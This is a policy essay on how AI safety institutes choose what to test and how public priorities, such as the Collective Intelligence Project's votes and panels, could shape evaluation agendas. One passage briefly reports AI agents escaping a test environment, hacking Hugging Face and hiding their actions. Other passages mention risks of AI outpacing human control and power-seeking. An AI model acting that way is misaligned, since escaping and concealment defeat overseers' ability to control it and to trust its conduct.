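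AISI does not publish its full agenda because it considers some of its work too sensitive to disclose. Companies also influence what AISI can test, since it relies on their voluntary cooperation for access to new models.

### How the agenda has changed

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled them telling him that AI was improving ever faster and would greatly affect employment, national security and the work of government. The leaders of companies whose systems AISI would later test therefore helped persuade the government that it needed such a body.

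In the founding paper for the AI Security Institute (AISI), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expected early evaluations of AI's effects on society to include privacy, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and trust in institutions. But the first results AISI published, from tests in April 2024, concerned cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, according to its *Fourth progress report*.

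The government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" on 14 February 2025. None of the institute's descriptions of the six domains published that year mentions discrimination or privacy. The tests published in 2024 had already concentrated on security and loss of control, so the new name may not explain the omission. AISI might also have studied discrimination without publishing the work.

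Societal resilience was a new subject for 2025, so the agenda did not simply become narrower. AISI planned to track how people and organisations use AI and to look for large-scale problems, such as overreliance on AI, unreliable outputs that damage health, and job losses that threaten economic stability. It prioritised sectors that affect people's lives most, especially where people encounter AI in ways they cannot control or consent to. AISI was also exploring ways to combat AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

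Security has remained prominent in testing. The AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 and found that the model could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on research into more than 30 advanced systems, also includes cyber, chemistry and biology among its main subjects.

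#### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about growing risks. Burnham had their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) published the next day. AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the directors wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they were highly uncertain but believed AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

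The government also described a further £500 million in the Budget for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). It did not say how much would go to testing, so the effect on AISI's capacity could be large or small.

The letter shows that AISI's specialists tell ministers which risks are growing, and the government's priorities then inform what AISI studies. One advantage is that the specialists can examine systems that few other people can access. But a harm could stay off the agenda if neither the specialists nor ministers were looking for it.

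AISI's choices may also influence testing in other countries. Burnham plans to seek an international agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, and AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. Standards for how developers test their systems could easily end up focusing on the risks that AISI already knows how to measure.

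#### Responding to incidents

Governments also change their plans after something goes wrong. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of the House of Commons, describes how agents from an OpenAI model escaped a testing environment, hacked into the company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. After this and other incidents in the summer of 2026, the British government announced a new capability for responding to incidents involving AI agents.

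An escaped agent is a good reason to act, but some harms never produce a newsworthy incident. For example, people might slowly come to trust chatbots more than their own judgement without any single event revealing the change. AISI's monitoring of AI use could detect it. Asking people about their lives with AI might detect it sooner, or reveal a problem that AISI had not thought to monitor.

### Present harms and future dangers

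Experts disagree about which AI risks exist, how likely they are and how to reduce them, as Rough points out. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes British legislators as similarly caught between preventing a future catastrophe and addressing harms AI already causes.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026) was more concerned with present harms. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, it described sexualised deepfake images of women and girls, systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee acknowledged that the government had taken important steps to reduce some risks, especially to national security.

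Many of these harms are unlikely to meet AISI's criteria. Facial recognition cameras that wrongly identify shoppers as thieves could affect thousands of people, but they don't depend on the most advanced AI. Neither does much of the older software for sorting job applications. If the public ranked either problem first, AISI could reasonably reply that its expertise was in newer systems and that other regulators were responsible.

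That reply would be more convincing if someone else were clearly testing for the problem. The committee found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates them, which leaves gaps. Funders of children's cancer research had a similar problem, as each may have assumed that another was paying for the neglected questions. A public list of AI risks could therefore be useful even if AISI tested only some of them, because other bodies could take on the rest.

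#### A choice that evidence cannot settle

Technical knowledge can improve these decisions, but it cannot always settle them. Suppose specialists agree that one risk has a 1% chance of harming a million people next year, while another is certain to harm 10,000. Both would harm 10,000 people on average, since 1% of a million is 10,000. Some people would test for the first risk first because a disaster on that scale could overwhelm hospitals and other services. Others would start with the second because it is certain to harm people.

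Specialists could still help by explaining which test would be more informative. If everyone already knew how the second harm happened, testing for it again might achieve little. But if both tests were equally informative, the choice would depend on what people value, and AI expertise would not entitle anyone to a larger say.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten weaknesses in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The first is that acceptable harms and risk thresholds have not been defined. The report concludes that the government, which answers to Parliament and draws on research, must decide which risks society should accept.

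This is an argument for democratic control through elected politicians, and Burnham likewise wants AI's future "shaped by elected governments serving the public". Elections give such decisions legitimacy, but ministers learn little from them about which risks the public wants tested. Someone who votes for a party because of its health and tax policies hasn't said whether AISI should spend its next month testing for cybercrime or for emotional dependence on chatbots. Ministers could ask the public that question and still make the final decision themselves.

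### The United States

On 13 September 2024, leaders and staff of the US AI Safety Institute attended a listening session about their work. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) lists participants from 15 organisations, including six universities, the Mozilla Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the National Fair Housing Alliance. The session took place two months before an international network of AI safety institutes first met.

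Participants agreed that threats to national security and cybersecurity could have far-reaching consequences, but they also wanted the institute to cover harms from current uses of AI, including bias in language models and failures of AI systems in critical infrastructure such as the water supply. They also argued that testing a model alone cannot show how safe it is for the people who use it or are affected by its use. For example, a chatbot that gives medical advice might be fairly safe when a nurse checks its answers but dangerous when a frightened parent uses it at night.

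To widen involvement, participants suggested that the institute combine formal requests for comment with informal outreach, help create a system for reporting AI harms, and let independent groups analyse the reports. They also suggested that governments offer civil society organisations incentives to respond. Some participants questioned the usual practice of asking people to list harms, and proposed asking how AI affects the balance of power between groups. The JLA similarly advises against asking patients for "research questions", because the wording of a request affects who answers and what they mention.

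The session was a consultation with little lay input, since the organisers invited academic and civil society leaders to give expert feedback. The National Fair Housing Alliance could perhaps speak for people whom biased systems had harmed, much as a charity speaks for patients. But the published summary contains no ranking of risks and no response from the institute, so it does not show that the session changed what the institute tested.

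The institute's successor is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

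Hacking is the best-documented subject of current American government testing. In August 2026, weeks after AI agents had breached companies, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House did not disclose the document, the measures testers would use or when companies would start, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

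According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the original American AI safety institute, introduced a platform that grades AI models in selected areas. Other testing may be taking place out of public view.

Participants in the 2024 session had asked the institute to explain its mission more clearly and to give more information about how models reached their test results. The later secrecy makes even informal public influence difficult, because Americans cannot object to gaps in a framework they have not seen, as British campaigners can when they read AISI's six domains and find discrimination missing.

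### Priorities agreed by scientists

Experts can also set priorities across national borders. After its first year, the AI Security Institute argued that countries should agree in advance which harms concern them and how to detect those harms. At the 2025 Singapore Conference on AI, scientists from different parts of the world identified priorities for AI safety research, which they published as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

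The scientists built on the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 33 governments. They organised the subject around "defence in depth", which means giving a system several layers of protection in case one fails. They also called on the public to help secure good outcomes from AI, although the conference gathered scientists to choose the priorities.

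Most of these scientists could not have voted in a JLA partnership, which excludes researchers who do not treat patients. They came from many countries, but a scientist in Singapore and another in Canada may have more in common with each other than with a call-centre worker whose employer uses AI to monitor her.

Scientists are probably the right people to answer many technical questions, such as whether a test measures an AI system's full abilities or how many times researchers should repeat it. A lay panel would have little to contribute on these. Lists made by researchers may also be more likely to lead to research. Members of the network of children's emergency specialists, for example, studied most of their own priorities. The case for including other people is stronger for deciding which harms to look for.

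### Where the public has a say

The AI Security Institute (AISI) already asks the public for its views. Its human influence team surveyed more than a thousand people about chatbots that behave like humans, and most British respondents agreed that AI should disclose that it is not human. In June 2026, AISI released RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems disclose their identity when people ask.

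The test closely matches what people said they wanted, but this does not show that the survey led to it. AISI might have built the test anyway, since deception was already part of its agenda. A record of why the team chose the subject would show whether the survey influenced the choice, and would take much less work than an audit of health research funding.

The societal resilience team's interviews and field observations could give the public more influence, because AISI expects the evidence to help it identify new risks to track. In NIHR's terms, though, people who only describe how they use AI are participants and are not involved in the research. A care worker might tell an interviewer that an AI scheduling system leaves her no time to talk to residents. AISI could add that risk to its agenda, but she would have no vote in the decision.

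The government's original plans contained other possible routes for public input. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expected AISI to seek input on its first research agenda from "a broad range of partners", which need not include the public. It also suggested that AISI might support a clear process for the public to report harms from AI systems, and might develop platforms for gathering "collective input" on risk assessment. The plans did not commit AISI to either idea, and AISI's later explanation of how its list may change mentions neither.

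The public can also influence testing less directly, through Parliament. On 13 October 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former employees of AI companies, four current developers, and then AISI and senior officials, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Voters can ask their MPs to raise a neglected risk at such hearings, though the committee cannot make AISI add a new test.

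In the call for evidence published alongside its November report, the committee asked about Britain's role in securing a global convention on AI safety and security. Someone who wanted AISI to test whether companion chatbots make teenagers lonelier would have to include that request in an answer about an international treaty.

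## What does the public say should be tested?

In June 2023, 1,000 Americans voted on what it would take to make AI safe for the public. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that brings public input into decisions about AI, ran the vote over two weeks to find risks worth building evaluations for. It seems to be the closest any exercise has come to asking the public to help set an evaluation agenda.

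According to the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP)'s *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), OpenAI took part as a "committed audience". It agreed to attend a roundtable, consider the findings and respond to them, but did not promise to act on them. CIP recruited participants to match the American population in age, gender, income and region, and told them the process would inform decisions at leading AI companies.

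CIP focused on evaluations partly because they are specific enough to act on. Researchers can also add them one at a time, so the public doesn't have to settle on a single risk. If people worry about both manipulation and bias, researchers can build a test for each.

### Voting on pairs of statements

Participants voted on how to finish a sentence about making AI safe for the public, which stopped at "I want to make sure…". The website All Our Ideas showed them pairs of endings and asked which one in each pair they preferred. They could also write their own endings for later participants to vote on. CIP wrote the first 92 endings, and participants added 44 that passed moderation, for a total of 136.

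Salganik and Levy created the website and explain its method in *Wiki surveys* (2012). Choosing between two options at a time forces people to set priorities, because they cannot rate everything as equally important. Cheating is also difficult, because voters don't choose which pairs they see. New York City used the website to gather ideas for its sustainability plan. The mayor's office supplied 25 ideas, and respondents contributed 464 more.

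The website's usual score runs from 0 to 100. A statistical model uses the votes to estimate how much each person values each statement. A statement's score is the estimated chance that a randomly chosen voter would prefer it to another statement chosen at random, so a statement that wins as often as it loses scores 50. Suppose there are only four statements, and one has an 80% chance of beating the first of its rivals and a 60% chance of beating each of the other two. Its score is the average of those chances, 67.

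CIP says its "priority score" is based on the ratio of wins to losses. A score of 67 means roughly two wins for every loss. The score is relative, so a statement that everyone agrees with can still score low if people agree with the others more.

Moderators removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant, or impossible for CIP to act on. They removed one person's statement that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. This made sense in a search for tests, but it meant that the vote could not measure how many people wanted AI development to stop.

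### What people put first

The five highest-scoring statements all came from participants, who had written only about a third of the pool. If authorship had no effect on scores, the chance of this would be about 0.3%.

The highest-scoring statement, at 67, was that people should fully understand what AI models are and how they work. The person who wrote it added that "over reliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern". The second, that there should be enough regulation to make AI a positive for society, scored 66. Two statements scored 64. One was that there should be controls such as fact-checking and the detection of hate speech and planned violence, and the other was that AI should be used to help people and not to hurt them. A statement about preventing subversive uses and making developers more open scored 63.

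These statements may have done well partly because they are broad. Hardly anyone would object to AI helping people, but a narrow statement about copyright appeals mainly to people who have thought about the issue. CIP also printed the scores without margins of error, so the difference between 67 and 66 may be due to chance. The result is stronger evidence that participants could express what other people cared about than that they had found risks specialists didn't know about.

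The lowest-scoring proposal, at 20, was to get rid of regulations and let AI "run wild". A proposal to regulate AI like nuclear weapons had the third-lowest score, 35. Participants seem to have wanted regulation, but not the strictest kind.

CIP also grouped the statements into 15 categories and averaged the scores in each. Oversight, understanding and governance came first. Misuse, which includes scams, disinformation and help with weapons, ranked highest among the specific risks. CIP concluded that people care more about good governance than about any particular risk.

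The question's wording may have contributed to this result, since "I want to make sure" prompts people to name safeguards as well as dangers. Someone who mainly fears AI-designed weapons might still vote for human oversight, because oversight could help with weapons and with much else. Ranking oversight first would then be sensible, but it would not show which danger the person feared.

### Which concerns a model test could address

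In an appendix, CIP suggested ways to assess each category. Some involve testing an AI model, while others involve studying its users or the company that built it. The table lists the categories from the highest average score to the lowest and shows whether CIP suggested testing a model for each.

| Place | Category | Statements | Model test? | Assessments suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oversight | 5 | No | Reviews of companies' internal policies |
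| 2 | Understanding | 5 | Partly | Tests of whether a model is explainable, and studies of how users think it works |
| 3 | Governance | 32 | No | Reviews of companies' internal policies |
| 4 | Misuse | 19 | Yes | Tests of how far a model can help with harmful uses |
| 5 | Performance and truthfulness | 12 | Yes | Tests of accuracy across tasks |
| 6 | Advanced AI | 10 | Yes | Tests for power-seeking and similar behaviour |
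| 7 | Ecosystem | 6 | No | Economic analysis of the AI industry |
| 8 | Diversity and inclusion | 14 | Yes | Tests for bias |
| 9 | Social and economic | 21 | Partly | Tests for political bias, and social research on inequality |
| 10 | Legality | 5 | Partly | Tests for discrimination, and checks on companies |
| 11 | Ethics and behaviour | 18 | Partly | Tests for toxic replies and privacy violations, and user studies |
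| 12 | Cognitive impact | 3 | Partly | Tests for overreliance, and long-term studies of thinking and learning |
| 13 | Wellbeing | 4 | No | Mental health studies and quality-of-life surveys |
| 14 | Accessibility and who is affected | 9 | No | Accessibility audits and user research |
| 15 | Non-interference | 3 | No | Studies of the effects of regulation |

The counts add up to 166, so some of the 136 statements probably belong to more than one category.

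Testing a model could address four categories directly and help with another five, but it could do little about the concerns that ranked highest. Testing a chatbot can't show whether the company's board would delay a dangerous release. Of the top three categories, only understanding has a suggested model test, and CIP noted that a model's ability to explain itself is just one part of public understanding.

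An institute that studies users as well as models could cover more of the list. For example, AISI already runs experiments with volunteers, so it could investigate some effects on wellbeing that a model's answers alone would not reveal.

CIP accepted that the main concerns went beyond evaluations. Only one of its six recommendations was to create new evaluations, which would cover overreliance. It also asked companies to monitor the effects of AI after release, show that they enforce their rules on acceptable use, share data on how people use their products and help the public understand AI. It called for permanent forums for public input as well.

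The winning statement is not clear evidence that overreliance was the public's greatest fear. It combined overreliance with understanding, and people may have voted for it because of either. Cognitive impact, the category in which CIP suggested tests for overreliance, came 12th out of 15. CIP also relied on a discussion with a few participants, who explained the fear in more detail.

### OpenAI's reply

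Six participants joined the roundtable with OpenAI. One worried that AI would make people lose the ability to think critically, just as satellite navigation had stopped them from memorising routes. She saw herself "falling into that same trap" in her daily use of ChatGPT. Another feared that governments and other people would rely on AI for decisions until individuals lost control over their lives. The participants raised at least two dangers, loss of skill and loss of control, that would need different studies.

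OpenAI responded in the published report, as it had promised. It agreed that there was "a need for more thorough evaluation and clearer articulation of the overreliance issue" and said it was "committed to advancing research initiatives and fostering partnerships aligned with the report's recommendations". OpenAI did not commit to building a particular test, give a deadline or budget, or promise to publish results. It also did not respond to the recommendations one by one.

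OpenAI had already discussed overreliance in its system card for GPT-4, a document about that model's risks, so the public had not alerted the company to an unknown danger. The vote could still have given OpenAI a reason to make overreliance a higher priority, but the reply does not show that this happened.

OpenAI also sent the poll to some ChatGPT users. CIP does not say whether their votes are among the 1,000, which matters because people who use chatbots may have different fears from those who avoid them.

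#### Overreliance on AISI's agenda

In May 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) included "widespread human overreliance on AI systems" among the large-scale risks it wanted to model. This matches the winning statement from two years earlier, but there is no evidence that the vote was the reason. CIP listed Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became AISI, as a partner in 2023, so the idea could have reached the institute that way. AISI's staff could equally have got the idea from OpenAI's system card or from older research on people's tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems.

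### Public panels

Panels give a few people time to learn about a subject and discuss it, whereas a vote collects short answers from many. The People's Panel on AI met for a week around the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Its members came from across England, talked to experts and attended public events about AI. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) records the recommendations they then presented. The first was to create a global governing body for AI, so the panel, like the American voters, put better governance ahead of any test.

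Some of its members later joined an advisory panel for Public Voices in AI, a year-long programme that ended in March 2025. The organisers chose the panel's six members for their varied experience of public engagement, according to Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI*. Five of them wrote Connected by Data's article *Beyond Tech Experts*. They included a retired librarian who now works in a café, a full-time carer and a consultant who designs war games.

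The panel members described themselves as "experts in our own lives". They were particularly concerned about schools using AI without enough thought about its effect on young learners. They also wanted developers to hear from older people who might miss human contact when a service introduces AI, and to consider how South Asian communities might see AI in healthcare. They asked the government to teach the public about AI. They also argued that good engagement, unlike market research, means thinking through design decisions together.

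Researchers could turn some of these concerns into evaluations, for instance by comparing how much pupils remember after studying with and without a chatbot. But the panel advised a research programme, and nobody asked it to rank risks for an AI safety institute. The views of six people with experience of public engagement also can't show what the country as a whole would put first.

### AISI's attitude survey

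In March 2024, the AI Security Institute and the polling company Deltapoll surveyed a much larger group, 1,583 British adults, about human-like chatbots. The institute's *Should AI systems behave like people?* explains that it did so partly to ensure that researchers and policymakers did not decide alone what counts as "safe" behaviour.

About 61% of respondents opposed chatbots expressing emotions such as joy or loneliness, but only 26% objected to stock phrases such as "happy to help". Respondents opposed people forming relationships with AI by 65% to 17%, even if the relationships might make people less lonely. They were much less certain about whether an AI system could be immoral or take the blame for what it did.

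People tend to agree with whatever statement they read, so AISI showed half the respondents one form of each statement and the other half the opposite. For example, some judged whether it was acceptable to insult a chatbot, and others whether it was wrong.

Answers like these can help testers decide which behaviour to count as a problem. They are less useful for deciding what to test, because AISI had already chosen the subject and written the statements. Salganik and Levy describe an experiment in which researchers asked people what they valued in a job. When the researchers offered five answers, almost everyone chose one of them. When people could answer freely, nearly 60% gave an answer not among the five.

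In CIP's 2023 vote, making sure that people don't become too attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners scored 37, one of the five lowest results. In the survey a year later, British respondents had their clearest and most consistent views on that subject. The two results are compatible, because someone can strongly dislike such relationships and still think that other dangers matter more.

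People's use of AI has also changed quickly. AISI later surveyed more than 2,000 British adults and found that a third were using AI for emotional support or social interaction, according to Tech World BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support* (2025). An institute still using the 2023 ranking might give little attention to a risk that far more people now face.

### Global Dialogues and Weval

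In February 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) launched Global Dialogues, a more permanent way to collect public input. Participants answer questions online and respond to one another's views. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people across 70 countries. Two-thirds of participants used AI for emotional support at least once a month. While 81% saw AI as a valuable educational tool for children, 87% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on it.

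The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) also claims to have influenced governments. Its *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports that partners including the British and American AI safety institutes used the dialogues to "stress-test assumptions and shape evaluation agendas". The 2023 exercise sought this kind of influence, but CIP gives no example of a test that either institute added, dropped or changed as a result. CIP and AISI were in contact, since they have worked together on a study of whether chatbots improve people's political knowledge.

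Users of Weval, the Collective Intelligence Project's platform for building evaluations, write prompts for AI models and a rubric for what a good answer should contain. Weval's subjects include mental health and regional law, according to the project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals*.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) brought together about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives for an evaluation of political bias. They produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers, and CIP found more than 70% agreement across the political groups on what counts as bias. In October 2026, CIP described a similar evaluation on free expression, built with input from 2,200 people in the United States, Britain and India.

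A related project in India, Samiksha, starts from people's everyday needs. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) describe working with civil society organisations and communities to develop tests of healthcare chatbots. CIP reports that the wider project, which also covers farming, education and law, has collected more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages.

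These projects show that lay people can contribute to the content of an AI test. They have less influence on what gets tested. In the political bias project, participants decided what bias means, but only after CIP had chosen to test for it. In the 2023 vote, by contrast, people could raise almost any subject, but nobody had promised to build the tests.

### From a worry to a testable question

Recent polls strongly suggest that many people are uneasy about AI. Gold (2026) reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* that half of the voters in a September 2026 poll thought AI was moving too fast. But an institute could not choose a test from that answer, because those voters might be worried about job losses, cyberattacks or fake videos, or might just want more time to adjust.

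Polls about specific risks are more useful, but they usually let people say they are worried about every risk. Suppose 100 people answer a poll about two risks. Thirty worry only about fake videos, ten worry only about cyberattacks, and 60 worry about both but consider cyberattacks worse. Fake videos would come first in the poll, by 90 to 70. If the same people had to choose one risk to test for, cyberattacks would win by 70 to 30.

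Even a survey that forced people to choose would rank only their worries, and one worry can lead to several questions. In NatCen's British survey, the share of people concerned about using AI to assess who is eligible for welfare rose from 44% in 2022/23 to 59% in 2024/25. One of them might fear that the software makes mistakes, another that it treats disabled people unfairly, and a third that no human will listen to an appeal.

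Researchers could turn the fear of unfair treatment into a test of whether the software rejects disabled people more often than other applicants with the same entitlement. They could give it matched applications that differ only in whether the applicant is disabled and compare the decisions. The government could respond to the fear about appeals without testing any software, by giving people the right to appeal AI decisions to a human. In the same survey, 65% said being able to do this would make them more comfortable with AI.

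People can also be very worried about a danger that researchers already understand well. In that case, enforcing a rule might help them more than another study.

How analysts sort people's answers can also affect which worries stand out. YouGov used AI to interview people in Britain about AI and to describe the topics they raised. Overreliance appeared within the topic of education, skills and public understanding, which 27% of people discussed. Someone looking only at the topic names could easily miss it, just as a reader of CIP's category rankings could miss the overreliance in the winning statement.

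National totals can hide differences between groups. NatCen found that 39% of the general population was concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. A ranking by overall concern would place facial recognition lower than the people most worried about it would. Attitudes also differ by region. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds the most optimism about AI in Southeast Asia and more scepticism in North America and Europe, so the priorities of 1,000 Americans are a poor substitute for asking people in Britain or Indonesia.

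Small differences in wording also matter. CIP reports that 58% of participants agreed AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives. Agnew, its research director, reports 37% for a similar comparison with government representatives. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, suggests using polls only for rough judgements and reading their results to no more than one significant digit. She also questions whether paid volunteers represent everyone else well, since academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 American states.

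A general question about worry also mixes several judgements. An institute that asked the public only "What worries you most?" would not know whether people were naming the most likely harm, the worst one or one they had already encountered. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists to assess 24 risks over three rounds, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. The specialists rated each harm's probability and severity separately from their overall concern about it. They expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from AI's dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Overreliance, which featured in the Americans' winning statement, was not among these.

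## How could the partnership process be adapted to AI evaluations?

Polls and votes can show what worries the public, but they don't turn those worries into questions that researchers can test, as the JLA process might. Nobody seems to have published a proposal to use the process for an AI safety institute. However, several people have proposed other kinds of outside input, and one JLA partnership has dealt with a digital technology.

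### Existing proposals

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) comes closest to proposing a permanent role for outsiders in AI testing. It distinguishes looking for known kinds of failure, which automated tools do well, from discovering harms that nobody has listed yet. It suggests measuring discovery by how fast new categories of harm are found. It also recommends lasting involvement by evaluators who are not developers, and proposes to "fund non-Western evaluation as a recurring budget line". The model is American drug regulation, where a 1993 guideline made it a standing expectation that drug trials would include women, which goodwill alone had not achieved. The outside evaluators could all be specialists, though, so the proposal might broaden the agenda without giving lay people a say in it.

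Proposals for lay input tend to be more general, like the Collective Intelligence Project's call for public forums and the requests for wider involvement that the Institute for Advanced Study recorded at the 2024 listening session. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent British assembly on AI and society, made up of randomly selected citizens. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026), calls for "docking points" in international forums, where officials would consider the results of public deliberations from around the world. These last two proposals cover AI policy as a whole. An assembly could recommend a test, but neither proposal would oblige an institute to respond.

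Other work involves the public in judging particular systems. *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* offers scientists guidance on working with people who have lived experience. In 2025, the innovation charity Nesta ran 36 workshops with 281 members of the public and social care users. Participants weighed the risks and benefits of two AI tools. One analyses responses to government consultations, and the other reduces social workers' paperwork. The developers accepted all of the participants' recommendations. This is encouraging, but the participants judged tools that other people had selected. Adding a safeguard to one product may also be easier for a developer than replacing a planned test with another would be for an institute.

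### The partnership on digital mental health

The nearest precedent is a JLA partnership on digital technology for mental health, set up in October 2016. Hollis, Sampson and colleagues report in *Identifying research priorities for digital technology in mental healthcare* that 644 people took part in its first round. The organisers gathered 1,529 questions, including some from clinical guidelines, and condensed them into 369. They then removed questions that were too broad, concerned policy or only asked for information, which left 137. Existing research had answered only three of those.

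In the second survey, 628 people voted on the remaining 134 questions. At the workshop, 27 people ranked a shortlist of 26. Their top priority, which had also come first in the survey, was to find out the benefits and harms of digital care compared with seeing a professional in person, and how losing that human contact affects people.

The process therefore worked for a technology as well as an illness, but the steering group excluded the general effects of digital technology to keep the project manageable. A peer support group on social media was in scope because people used it to improve their mental health, but a feed that made a healthy teenager depressed probably would not have been. An AI partnership that made the same exclusion would miss many of the harms an AI safety institute might want to find.

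Hollis and colleagues also found that specific questions tended to rank below general ones in the second survey, perhaps because a question about one app matters only to people who might use it. In both surveys, 82% of respondents were confident with digital technology. The organisers held five workshops for less confident people, but only 33 attended.

MindTech, the research centre that proposed the partnership, says the 2018 list recently informed NIHR funding calls. The list predates much of today's AI, but MindTech considers the questions still important and largely unanswered.

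Some priority-setting exercises on AI have left patients out. *Mitigating Antimicrobial Resistance by Innovative Solutions in AI (MARISA)* used a "modified James Lind Alliance approach" to produce a list of ten priorities on AI and drug-resistant infections, based on interviews with eight experts. *Research priorities for data science and artificial intelligence in global health* used a different method, in which 51 experts scored 155 ideas. These lists may be useful, but an institute that followed either example would be asking the kind of people it already consults.

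### Who would take the patients' place

Suppose AISI funded a partnership on the advice that AI systems give people about health, money, work and the law. A university or charity would lead it, with a trained facilitator as chair. In a JLA partnership, the patients are the people with the condition, but here at least four groups could claim the patients' place.

Users of AI are the obvious participants because they know what people ask chatbots, including questions they would be embarrassed to ask a doctor. But most people who use chatbots every day presumably like them, and someone who relies on one too heavily may not notice.

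Workers often have no choice about using AI. A call-centre worker who has to read out answers from an AI system hears how it fails with confused or angry callers. She may also fear that the system will replace her, and testing the quality of its advice would not show whether it will. Trade unions could help recruit workers like her, but would miss non-members.

People harmed by AI advice know most about how the harm happens. Someone who lost their home because a chatbot gave them the wrong appeal deadline could explain why the answer seemed believable and what might have made them check it. They also have a strong claim to a place in the partnership on grounds of fairness. However, their experience is of harms that have already occurred, and nobody has lived through the worst disasters that AISI tests for.

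A random sample of residents would include people who avoid AI and people it affects without their knowledge, such as the client of an adviser who secretly relies on a chatbot. Residents also pay for AISI through their taxes. Many participants would need time to learn about the subject, and those who agreed to take part might still differ from those who declined.

*Who should I involve in my research and why?* gives members of the public the role of considering the common good and how to spend public money, and warns that patients cannot stand in for them. But when the purpose is to learn from experience, it recommends involving whoever has the most relevant experience. An AI partnership needs both groups, so it could give eight of 24 places at the final workshop to users, workers and people who have been harmed, and another eight to residents drawn by lot.

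### Who would take the clinicians' place

The remaining eight places would go to practitioners who deal with the effects of AI advice on other people. *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)* (2024) similarly recommends combining "experiential experts" with "domain experts", but its domain experts include data scientists and historians. Clinicians in a JLA partnership must work with patients. The AI partnership would keep the JLA's narrower rule, so expertise alone would not entitle an AI researcher to vote.

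Teachers can compare many pupils before and after they started using chatbots, although they may be thinking mostly about cheating and marking. Doctors and nurses meet patients who have followed AI advice. They probably see more of the people it failed than of those who got a good answer and stayed at home, so they could overestimate the harm.

Security staff at banks know about scams that most customers never notice, but their employers may not let them describe what they have seen, and AISI already works closely with security experts. Debt advisers, social workers and legal advisers help people who could lose a great deal by following bad advice. Many of these professionals work for small organisations that can't easily spare them for a day, so the partnership would have to pay for someone to cover their work.

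Two teachers, two doctors or nurses, two bank security staff and two debt or legal advisers would fill the eight practitioner places. Lay people would outnumber practitioners two to one, whereas a JLA workshop aims for a balance between patients and clinicians. The imbalance seems reasonable because no single profession is responsible for AI advice the way clinicians are for treatment. Other subjects would need different practitioners. For example, security staff might fill most of the places in a partnership on cyberattacks.

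AISI's staff could join the steering group without voting, as researchers do in JLA partnerships. AI companies could answer factual questions but would not be members, as the digital mental health partnership excluded developers from its steering group. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) argues that outside input is essential for accountability because institutions' incentives often conflict with safety. That argument applies to AISI too, because its staff may prefer questions they already know how to test.

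### Adapting the steps

The partnership would first agree on a specific scope, such as the advice chatbots give, so that people have something definite to think about. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023), based on interviews with 12 practitioners and experts, found that companies struggled to involve the public when a system had no clear use. Chatbots have thousands of uses, so asking about "AI" in general would probably produce a list of vague hopes.

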